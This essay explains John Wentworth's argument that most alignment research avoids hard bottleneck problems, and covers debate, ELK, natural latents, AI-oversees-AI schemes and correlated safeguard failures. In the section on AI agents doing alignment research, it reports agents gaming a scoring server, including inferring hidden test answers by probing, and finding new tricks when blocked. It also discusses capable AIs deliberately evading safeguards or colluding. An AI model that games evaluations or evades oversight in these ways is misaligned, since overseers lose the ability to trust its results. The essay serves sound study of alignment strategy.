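# John Wentworth's argument that most alignment research is streetlighting

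## What Wentworth claims, and the background to it

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. He argues that most people in the field choose problems because they are easy, and that little work goes into the problems on which human survival may depend. He makes this argument in three posts published between 2022 and 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research first appears.

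He opens the last of them, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), with an old joke. A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he lost them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but "this is where the light is". Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, when the answer that matters lies elsewhere. He claims that "the large majority of AI Safety researchers and activists" do this, taking up easy problems rather than "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". He allows for exceptions, including the people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference, who he says mostly avoid streetlighting.

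Wentworth's claim has two parts that need separate support. The first is that ease influences which problems researchers choose, and the second is that the easy problems are the wrong ones. Choosing easy problems would be reasonable if they were also the ones that needed solving.

A bottleneck problem is one that people must solve for the whole effort to succeed, however much they achieve on the others. Wentworth borrows the idea from programming. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 95 of them in one slow routine. Making everything else instantaneous saves five seconds, while cutting the slow routine's time by a tenth saves nine and a half. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he applies this to alignment, arguing that partial progress on the bottleneck beats almost any progress elsewhere. Tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of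 work on a problem is likely to bring, can weigh against working on the bottleneck. If nobody can speed up the slow routine, it is worth trying to save the five seconds elsewhere.

Wentworth also wrote in the 2024 post that he had hoped alignment would become a field with settled questions and methods, and would then move much faster. By the end of that year he called this hope "basically dead". He wrote that some common methods had taken hold, but mostly around the easy problems.

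### Aligning present models and aligning superintelligence

Developers align today's chatbots largely by having people rate their answers and training the chatbots to give answers that score well. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a doctor can notice, and the developers can correct it. With superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, even experts would be unable to tell a sound plan from one that merely looks sound, so they could not rate its plans usefully.

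In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the harder task, solving alignment for "full-blown superintelligences", as getting the main benefits they could bring without losing control of them. Wentworth has AI of roughly this kind in mind. In the 2023 post he distinguishes the expertise such AI would require from "hacky tricks" that most people expect to fail once an AI becomes reasonably intelligent. He adds that nobody then had a significantly smarter-than-human system to test ideas on, and that by the time anybody did, it would probably be too late.

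Much of the work Wentworth criticises is called prosaic alignment, which is research, mostly experimental, on the machine-learning methods and models now in use. According to AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, the label comes from the assumption that scaling up present techniques will be enough to produce artificial general intelligence, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Researchers who assume this can test their proposals on existing systems. The label refers to the method rather than the goal, so prosaic research may or may not be streetlighting. Paul Christiano, who introduced the label, hoped to find techniques that would keep working at very high levels of capability.

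Debate is a prosaic proposal in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, in the hope that the exchange brings out the truth. For example, one AI might argue that a long computer program is safe to run, and the other that it hides a back door. The judge could not read the whole program, but can check the twenty lines the second AI points to.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the report. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, set it out in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in December 2021. The standard illustration, also used in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts what they will show over the next hour.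 A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to be there. The model may well represent the difference internally, because it has to work out what happens in the vault to predict the footage, but it outputs only the predicted footage.

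Asking the model does not solve this, because people would have to train it to answer questions about the vault and could grade its answers only by what they see. If someone has tampered with the cameras, they would grade the false answer "the diamond is safe" as correct. The problem remains unsolved. More than four years after ARC's report, Friedl (2026) and four co-authors were still trying to formalize it, using diagrams of the causal links between what an agent observes, decides and gains. In the 2024 post, Wentworth uses ELK as his example of a hard problem and debate as his example of an easy one.

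Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal activity. In the vault, an interpretability researcher would ignore the predicted footage and look inside the model for whatever changes when it predicts tampering. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks piece by piece, as probably the most broadly respected direction in the field.

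Researchers in agent foundations work out mathematically what agents, goals and abstractions are, and look for results that hold for any kind of AI. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's pioneers, with articulating and promoting this agenda. Wentworth gave two examples of the agenda's questions in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a May 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast.

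One example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by tracking the concentration around it. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions. But their models are equations for the chemistry, and nobody has a general way to work out a system's goal from such equations. Neural networks present the same difficulty on a larger scale.

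The other example is a financial market. Theorems in decision theory appear to show that a system must act as if it maximises a single measure of value if nobody can extract free money from it. Markets nearly meet this condition, but no such measure describes them, because the trades a market will accept depend on which traders have grown rich. Wentworth concluded that the theorems had assumed there was no such dependence on history and needed to be fixed.

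### Wentworth's own research programme

Wentworth has no formal training beyond an undergraduate degree. He works with David Lorell and has taught at MATS, a research training programme that places people new to AI safety with mentors. One participant wrote up Wentworth's workshops there in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

Wentworth researches what he calls natural abstractions. He hypothesises that the physical world favours certain concepts, so many different minds, human and artificial, will converge on roughly the same ones. If so, people might be able to find human concepts inside an AI, choose a suitable goal from among them, and direct the AI's planning towards it.

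Wentworth told AXRP that the way babies learn words is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting million-bit images into "apple" and "not apple", and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. A baby needs only one or two, so something must have already narrowed the options to a few sensible concepts before anyone says the word.

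Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result of this type. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable Λ that someone uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

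If X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature of the gas approximately meets both conditions. An observer can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once they know it, they learn nothing more about one chunk's molecules by examining the other's.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which satisfies mediation. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. A natural latent is enough because everything the two parts share has to pass through Bob's variable, so anything that both parts reveal must be recoverable from it. It is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, since either trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable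 must then be readable from each part alone, which is redundancy. The result still holds with small errors in the conditions.

The theory of natural latents does not supply a method for finding concepts in a real network, and for many distributions no natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months around the start of 2024 trying to build an image editor based on the theory. It did not work well, and Wentworth later considered the project a major mistake. In *The Plan*, at the end of 2025, Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold and described the search for the next one as wide open. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole area has between one and ten full-time researchers.

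The programme bears on the argument because Wentworth regards natural abstraction as the most robust bottleneck in alignment, meaning the one that blocks the widest range of otherwise workable plans. His own subject therefore tops his list of neglected problems. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* read most of it as a complaint from someone who prefers physics-style approaches to prosaic ones. That he ranks his own subject first proves little by itself, since someone who sincerely believes a problem is the bottleneck will work on it. People can also think poorly of the field's progress without sharing Wentworth's taste for theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises that progress too, but it is deeply sceptical of mathematical approaches and expects most advances to come from experiments.

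### How the three posts fit together

A researcher can grant that a technique will fail on superintelligence and still defend working on it, on the grounds that it helps to align the next generation of AIs, which will solve the harder problems. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment project, said in a podcast interview quoted in *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* that automated alignment researchers could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". If this defence holds, the charge of streetlighting largely fails, because work on the easier problems would lead to solutions to the harder ones. Wentworth argues against the defence in his first two posts.

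*Godzilla Strategies*, online by 11 June 2022, criticizes plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate, or a "maybe-somewhat-aligned" AI helps to design its successor. Wentworth compares them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla, and objects that they leave no way to recover from an error. In the comments, he narrowed his criticism to plans that rely on one AI to save people from another as the *primary* means of alignment. He wrote that using AIs as research assistants, with a human in the loop, had its own problems but was "basically not a Godzilla plan".

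Wentworth discussed AI research assistants in his post of 9 March 2023, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He argues there that people who do not understand alignment cannot tell good alignment research from bad, whether a human or an AI produces it. In *The Plan*, he still expects to hand some of the work to AIs if time runs short, but he thinks human understanding will probably limit how much that achieves.

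*The Field of AI Alignment* followed in late December 2024. In it, Wentworth treats the hope that near-term AIs will finish the job as a rationalisation and tries to explain why researchers accept it. He attributes this partly to the field rewarding visible output and partly to newcomers avoiding problems they see no way to start on. He also lists other rationalisations, including the claim that work on an easier version of a problem makes useful marginal progress on the full one. The two earlier posts offer little response to that claim beyond the remark about bottlenecks.

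### What the 2024 post takes as given

Wentworth states early in the 2024 post that he will mostly take the prevalence of streetlighting as given, and that convincing people who doubt it "is not a goal". He acknowledges that most researchers have some explanation of why their work is not streetlighting, or of why streetlighting is right in their case. He says a kinder post would answer each explanation, but it would run to hundreds of pages and nobody would write it. He refers objectors to his own "Why Not Just..." sequence, which argues against particular alignment plans, and to "How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge" by Nate Soares of MIRI.

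Wentworth therefore wrote the post for readers who already agree, and he tells the researchers he criticises that they are not its audience. He admits to speculating about how they are "being stupid internally", concedes that this is "very unfair" from their side, and apologises twice.

Readers have to look in the linked posts for evidence that most alignment research misses the bottlenecks. Wentworth's account of how researchers came to choose easy problems doesn't show this, as he acknowledges in a parenthesis. Under his model of how the field selects people, the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones.

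## Why Wentworth thinks AIs cannot be relied on to solve alignment

### One AI guarding against another

Researchers who propose having one AI oversee another know that the plan could fail. For example, one AI might become much more powerful than the other, or the two might cooperate against people. In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth accepts that listing such failures helps technical research, but he worries that the lists mislead people by suggesting that the plan will work once somebody has dealt with every item. He asks readers to imagine being the mayor of Tokyo when a team of clever researchers proposes using Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. The team has an answer to every problem the mayor can think of. Wentworth says the mayor should still refuse, because something nobody thought of will go wrong.

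Surprises are common in engineering, but engineers usually notice the fault and repair it. Wentworth argues that this fails when an AI is the main safeguard, because people are using the AI to notice problems they would miss themselves. If an AI overseer overlooks something, nobody else can catch it. In a debate, the judge depends on the two AIs to expose each other's errors, and never hears of an error that both leave out. Wentworth says that when one AI helps build its successor, developers with a better test for misalignment would already have used it on the first AI. A commenter replied that the test could still be useful on the successor, because the first AI might be aligned but not very capable, and pass, while its more capable successor fails.

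Other commenters asked whether a flawed guard might be better than none. Wentworth answered that "Tokyo still gets destroyed", and that people should picture the world in which the scheme has already failed. One commenter pointed out that this considers only the worst case, and that adding a guard could make the worst case less likely. The objection is sound for developers who will build the more powerful AI regardless, since a guard that stops it one time in three is worth having. It does not apply to developers who would build the AI only because they count on the guard. One of Wentworth's critics in the thread acknowledged the risk that people would overestimate their protection and become more reckless.

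### Whether many weak safeguards add up

Wentworth took the Godzilla image from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens, which ridicules the idea of using software to correct hardware errors. Several commenters pointed out that engineers do this all the time. Many servers use memory that corrects any single wrong bit and detects any two, and storage systems keep data safe when individual disks fail. One commenter, whose employer had sold billions of dollars' worth of products that work this way, argued that AI developers could combine safeguards too, adding any that catches some failures the rest miss. One safeguard might be an AI that can only switch another AI off. If it failed to act, people would be no worse off than without it.

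Wentworth replied that error correction works because engineers have an exact theory of it. They can use the work of Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming to prove how many wrong bits a code will detect and how many it will correct. He said he would be far more optimistic about using one AI to oversee another if alignment had a theory that solid. He also argued that AI safeguards would tend to fail together, which removes much of the benefit of having many.

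Suppose each of ten safeguards misses 20% of dangerous failures, independently of the others. The chance that a failure gets past all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose 5% of failures share some feature that defeats all ten safeguards. That chance rises to about 5%, roughly half a million times higher, and an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely change it. Ten safeguards are still better than one, since they let through about 5% of failures instead of 20%, but developers who assumed independence would badly underestimate the remaining danger.

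Another commenter explained why AI failures might be correlated. Disk arrays rely on disks failing at different times, so they are less dependable when all the disks come from one batch. Checksums, short numbers computed from a file to reveal changes, catch random damage but not a person who alters the file and computes a new checksum. The commenter expected advanced AI to pose a problem of deliberate evasion, because a capable AI with the wrong goals would work around the safeguards. Wentworth thought safeguards could fail together even without deception. If an AI began to reason in a new way, for instance by planning towards goals, every safeguard trained on its earlier reasoning could stop working at once.

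He conceded that excellent interpretability tools might give a Godzilla plan a decent chance, but he thought they would help about as much without the second AI, so it would add little. He told another critic that the key distinction was whether people understand the thing they are devising clever ways to control.

### Rival AIs and chains of AIs

One commenter compared powerful AIs to competing companies and political parties. Customers do better when companies compete for them, and small states do better when several superpowers want their allegiance. People could likewise reward whichever AI is more helpful. The commenter added that having two rival AIs need not mean more AI in the world, since the alternative may be two copies of the same one.

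Wentworth replied that people would have too little to bargain with. Once AIs reach human level, they can be copied easily, and he expected them to gain such a large advantage that human preferences would hardly matter. Competition could therefore help while AIs still need things that people control, but it would help less with superintelligence, the case Wentworth cares about most.

Another commenter said that serious proposals start with a Tokyo policeman whom the mayor understands, not with a monster. That policeman helps train a slightly more powerful one, and so on. If the next step would produce a real Godzilla, the latest policeman is still loyal and warns the mayor. Wentworth answered that a chain of 100 creatures, each trying to control the next, only adds places where something can go wrong. If every link had to hold, and each held 99% of the time independently of the others, the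 chain would hold about 37% of the time. Someone in the thread proposed using many interlocking chains, so that people could survive a single broken link. This would work if links broke for unrelated reasons, but not if the same flaw passed from policeman to policeman in every chain.

### The client's ignorance

Wentworth does not count AI research assistants as a Godzilla plan, but he has a different objection to them. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he starts from the comedy sketch "The Expert", in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert spends a minute explaining that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

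Wentworth argues that people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be in the client's position. They will not know what they need, what to ask or which requests make sense. He expects this ignorance to be the main bottleneck, and says that most proposals for automating alignment research only try to improve the expert, in this case the AI.

In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model, something like GPT-3, merely produces text that would plausibly follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model with interpretability tools and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss then trusts the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

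Clients also struggle to choose an expert. Wentworth borrows an example from the essayist Paul Graham, who wrote that people without good taste cannot recognise a good designer. AI developers face a similar problem when they decide which answers to reward in training. If they cannot tell expert alignment research from a convincing imitation, they will reward both.

In each of these examples the client also does not notice the problem, so trial and error cannot help. Similarly, developers cannot correct a flaw in an alignment proposal if nobody spots it.

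Better interfaces would prevent some mistakes. Wentworth recalls a story about an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear while landing, because the landing gear lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. Fitting a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever solved the problem. The designers could do this because they knew which mistake to prevent. Someone designing an interface for alignment research would need to know which mistakes its users were likely to make, which again takes expertise in alignment.

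Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to hand alignment over to AI to study the hard parts of alignment first. He does not expect people to become true experts soon, but he thinks partial understanding usually helps. The boss in his example would be somewhat more likely to question the model's answer after thinking about failures other than deception. In January 2025 he made a similar criticism of AI control research, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from AIs that may be misaligned. He argued that it does little about alignment research that looks right but is wrong.

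### Whether checking is easier than producing

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. A later reviewer of the 2023 post calls this the main source of hope for outsourcing, and says that Wentworth does not fully engage with it. The reviewer argues that if checking were no easier than producing, somebody who solved alignment could not convince most of the people who mattered.

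Even if checking is easier, people may not do it well enough. Imagine that an AI produces 100 alignment proposals, of which 10 are sound. A judge who accepts 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones accepts 9 sound proposals and between 4 and 5 unsound ones, so about 67% of the accepted proposals are sound. If the judge accepts 50% of the unsound ones, 45 of them are accepted and the share falls to 17%.

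A better AI would help. If 50 of the 100 proposals were sound, 64% of those accepted by even the second judge would be sound. But to train an AI to produce sound proposals, developers must decide which ones to reward, and if they judge as badly as the second judge, they will reward many unsound ones. They would also have no reliable way to tell whether the share of sound proposals had risen.

Commenters on the post objected that people routinely outsource work they cannot do themselves. Tim Cook could not have designed the iPhone alone, and no head of Boeing could design a whole airliner. Wentworth replied that in most such cases the client could have done each piece of the work, only needs to keep up appearances, or is buying a fairly standard product. He gave the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to build a customer-tracking app that turned out to be a mess.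 Another commenter noted that the uncle did not need to know how to code to see that the app was slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle could not tell which programmers were competent and could not afford to keep paying programmers until he found a good one.

Another commenter suggested that non-experts can commission almost anything if its success is easy to see. President Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to know whether astronauts had landed on the Moon. The commenter agreed with Wentworth that alignment does not yet have a test like this. Unlike with superintelligence, the sponsor of a Moon landing can also watch several rockets fail before one succeeds.

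Wentworth's argument may also count against human alignment research. One commenter observed that if people can't recognise a solution to alignment, they won't recognise one from a human colleague either, so having humans do the work is equally hopeless. In reply to a similar point, Wentworth said that human expertise can grow, and that people will be able to check more of an AI's work as they learn. On this reading, he gives a reason for people to study alignment before handing it over to AIs, but no reason to think AIs will never be useful. A commenter who hoped to automate alignment research agreed that people should do such work now, partly to prepare for automating it.

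People could also be good enough at judging human research but not at judging an AI's. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. Readers of a colleague's paper often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get things right. They may lack such evidence about an AI, which could have learned to write whatever its judges like.

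### Which alignment research people can check

Carlsmith argues that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to check than others. Tasks with a score to improve are the easiest. Experimental alignment research is harder to check, but it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder still, because the main way to test it is to think about it, and experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

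He proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve methods for checking the rest. He thinks this could work but may well fail. He wants to try partly because safety work done only by people might not keep up with AI development. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a feedback loop in which that development becomes more and more automated and accelerates.

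Computer-checked mathematics is the best case for checking. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so readers can accept the result without trusting or even understanding its author. They only need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Such a program could show Wentworth's client that no seven lines on a flat sheet are all perpendicular to one another, but somebody would first have to translate the request into mathematics. Much of what remains unsolved in alignment is this translation. For example, a computer can check the theorem about natural latents, but not whether a particular network's concepts are natural latents, or whether a goal built from them is a good one.

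### AI agents doing alignment research

AI agents now do a good deal of AI research. *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how OpenAI's own agents performed. OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

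These figures are about AI research in general, so they provide little evidence about who could check a solution to alignment. But they make the question more urgent, because people have more to check when agents complete more work.

An experiment on alignment itself gives more direct evidence. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. The weak teacher stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The agents devised and ran their own experiments, shared their findings on a forum, and submitted results to a server that scored them as follows:

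score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model performs after training on the correct answers. If the teacher got 60% of questions right and the ceiling was 80%, a student that got 70% right would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could submit unlimited attempts and the researchers acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the search. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance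 worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

The experiment supports the claim that checking can be easier than producing. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They also caught agents cheating. In the mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Other agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but by Wentworth's argument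 the tricks to worry about are the ones nobody notices.

The agents' behaviour also gives some reason to doubt that copies of one model would make independent mistakes. The nine copies soon settled on a few similar ideas when the researchers did not give them different starting points. The evidence is indirect because these were research ideas rather than safeguards.

Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, but acknowledges that most alignment problems are less neat. The server could score the agents because it held the correct answers, whereas people trying to align a superintelligence would have no such answers for the questions that matter most. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them, which is close to what Wentworth wrote about the client.

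Anthropic hopes that work on the easier problem will help solve the harder ones. If agents found teaching methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use them to train AIs to judge research that has no clear score. The reviewer of Wentworth's post had asked how anyone would know that such training carries over to alignment research, where people cannot reliably test it. In Anthropic's experiment, methods that did well on one task sometimes failed on another, and the researchers could tell only because they had the correct answers to both.

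## Why researchers would drift toward easy problems, and the proposed remedy

### Who stays in the field

Wentworth gives two reasons why researchers end up on easy problems. The larger one is selection, which can happen even if no one chooses badly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through MATS or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he stays, and funders keep paying him because they can easily see that progress, though they can hardly measure whether it improves humanity's chances of survival. Ryan Kidd of MATS disputes Wentworth's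 low opinion of debate research, but the same selection would occur even if Bob's research were valuable.

Suppose 50 newcomers a year start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 10% of the people working on hard problems stay, compared with 80% of those working on easy ones. By the second year, 62% of the field works on easy problems. Each group grows until as many people leave each year as join, which happens at 50/(1 − r) people, where r is the share who stay. That gives 50/0.9, or about 56 people, on hard problems and 50/0.2, or 250, on easy ones, so about 82% of the field ends up working on easy problems.

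By this calculation, recruitment alone would probably change little. At these rates, about 82 of every 100 newcomers would have to start on hard problems for the field to be evenly split. If people stayed on hard problems as long as they stay on easy ones, the field would split evenly with no change in recruitment.

The rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but this figure combines all research topics, so it doesn't show whether people working on hard problems leave sooner. Some of Wentworth's readers recognised the pattern in their own careers. One had tried the hard version of the problem several times, for months at a time, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out each time. Another said that short grants had delayed their decision to stop grinding out papers. These accounts show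 that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because people who recognise themselves in a post are more likely to comment on it.

Leaving a hard problem can also be the right decision. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, guessed that the field had lost about as much from people persisting with agendas that went nowhere. If Alice is making no progress, the field loses little when she moves on, provided she tells others what she tried. Several commenters therefore wanted researchers to publish their failures. One recalled that cognitive neuroscientists had wasted much effort repeating studies that others had run but never reported.

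Leo Gao objected that poor incentives are normal in science, and that a few people usually do good work anyway. Wentworth replied that the amount of poor work worried him less than the fact that poor work is what spreads. Gao answered that the same had been true of research on making AI more capable. The paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as they grow, went almost unnoticed when it came out. So an unpopular idea can win acceptance, but in this case larger models eventually produced results that anyone could see. Someone with an unpopular idea for aligning superintelligence may have no such results to show in time.

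### The laboratory head

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to the ideas that AI companies adopt. He describes a lab head called Sam, who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence and needs a safety strategy, either as political cover or out of honest concern. Sam meets two clever safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul holds a different view, which Sam can loosely interpret as sometimes permitting a race. Sam makes Paul's view official policy, and the version that spreads through the company is even friendlier to racing than Paul's own. The names clearly refer to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano.

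Sam could make the same choice sincerely, because people tend to find convenient arguments convincing. Wentworth offers no evidence that any company chose its strategy this way, although one of the post's harshest reviewers accepts that laboratories have incentives to think alignment is easy. It is also easy to tell the same kind of story about Wentworth. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who belongs to the ILIAD community that Wentworth praises, wrote a parody in which a physicist called John can criticise other researchers either carefully or provocatively. John finds that careful criticism would require him to understand their work, and adopts provocation as his official strategy. Almost anyone's beliefs can be explained by what they stand to gain, so this kind of explanation needs some independent sign that the belief is wrong.

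Jan Kulveit, of the ACS research group in Prague, thought the incentives around Anthropic and the funder Open Philanthropy were about as central as the problems Wentworth had described. Researchers there can gain money and status by adjusting their beliefs, and funders also have reasons to prefer work with visible progress. Kulveit later gave his own group as an example. At a retreat in early 2023, its members saw several promising ways to make language models more capable. They did not pursue or publish them, and instead worked on the theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit said nobody gives a group credit for steps it does not take, and that ACS had trouble keeping people and raising money from 2023 to 2025. Its funding has increased since 2026, which suggests that funders' preferences can change, and the group is now growing reasonably fast.

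### Flinching away

Selection explains who remains in the field, but Wentworth also sees newcomers turn to easy problems before anyone has had time to reward them for it. He explains this with a third imaginary researcher, Carol, who is also studying ELK. Carol notices that sensor tampering, as in the diamond example, can leave people unable to learn from mistakes, check a proposed solution or give the AI a reliable training signal. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensor feedback. According to Wentworth, this is the first time she has thought about the core of ELK. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to start, and she reflexively goes back to something easier.

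Wentworth calls this flinching away, and says that the justification comes afterwards. He lists four common forms:

- Carol adds an assumption that makes the problem simpler, and says that it would be impossible otherwise.
- She says that she is not trying to solve the whole problem, but that the easier version will bring useful partial progress.
- She says that her work is meant for near-term AIs, which will hopefully solve the harder problems.
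- She does not think about whether the easier problem helps to align superintelligence. The people around her treat her work as useful, and that is enough. Wentworth considers this the most common form.

He supports the first with a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one attempt. Apparently, they very reliably made unjustified assumptions. This is good evidence that people make such assumptions when they are stuck. But each level of a puzzle game has a solution, so an organiser knows that a participant who calls it impossible is wrong. Nobody knows whether ELK has a solution without Carol's assumption.

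Zach Stein-Perlman asked in the comments whether flinching actually happens. He argued that, even on a cynical view, researchers gain status by pointing out new difficulties, and that they have been rewarded for raising sensor tampering. Another commenter, TsviBT, replied that it absolutely does. TsviBT said that five years earlier people had openly admitted that the real problems were too difficult, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related to safety. Wentworth added that people protect the belief that their own research is valuable.

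TsviBT's example supports a different explanation from Wentworth's. The people in it had looked at the hard problem, judged it too hard and made a deliberate career decision, which is much closer to selection than to a reflex. Stein-Perlman's point is also limited, because a researcher can win praise for describing a difficulty and still avoid working on it.

Another commenter, who teaches people how to think in sessions of about ten hours, sometimes tries to bring them to the blank wall on purpose. They usually go quiet there, despite being told to think aloud. The commenter believes the real mental work begins then. If so, running out of things to say for a few seconds may be an ordinary part of research, and what matters is whether Carol comes back to the problem the next day.

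Wentworth says the details of Carol's justification hardly matter, because if somebody argues her out of one, she will find another. This makes his model difficult to test, because a researcher with several good reasons for her work would also have another ready when one failed. Researchers could write down in advance what result would make them abandon their approach, and others could check whether they did. Those who are flinching should find a new excuse when the result arrives, instead of changing course as those with good reasons should. Secure funding for several years would provide another test. If researchers who had it still abandoned hard problems within days, short grants could not be the cause.

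Carol's reason might also be correct even if she adopted it to escape discomfort. Whether near-term AIs can finish the job depends on what they can do and how well people can check their work, not on Carol's motives. Similarly, a theorist could avoid experiments because they might go badly, and justify that as easily as Carol justifies her choice. One commenter called agent foundations a castle in the clouds, and said the field's worst mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real systems.

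### Recruiting people with more technical tools

Wentworth's remedy follows from his view that people do not turn away from hard problems when they can see how to make progress. He says that physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start working on them immediately. He would therefore recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, whether or not they have the degree. He has tried to train people without this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

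Wentworth explained in the comments that he chose physics postdocs mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. Raw intelligence is necessary, but researchers usually get started on a problem by noticing that it resembles one they have studied and borrowing the tools that worked there. A physicist might ask, for instance, whether concepts summarise the world the way temperature summarises a gas. Wentworth thinks people can learn most of what they need on their own if they stay motivated.

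One commenter asked whether physicists make progress on the core problems or just "stare at the sheer cliff for longer". Wentworth's evidence is mostly his impression of people such as those he met at ILIAD. Researchers who see a way to start on a problem may also fail to solve it, as Wentworth did when he tried to build an image editor from natural latents.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reported that he had tried recruiting people for raw ability and that it had not worked. He also cited Scott Aaronson, a leading theoretical computer scientist who spent time on safety research at OpenAI. Segerie thought Aaronson had applied familiar techniques to a problem that suited them, which is what Wentworth criticises. The recruiting attempts do not test Wentworth's proposal very directly, because he wants broad technical knowledge as well as ability. Aaronson is harder to reconcile with the proposal,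 since he had plenty of both. Using a familiar tool can lead to initial progress on a hard problem or to streetlighting, depending on whether the researcher starts from the problem or from the tool.

Kulveit gave another reason for doubt in the later discussion. He said that when money and status reward a belief, intelligent people are no better protected against it than others, because they produce cleverer justifications for it.

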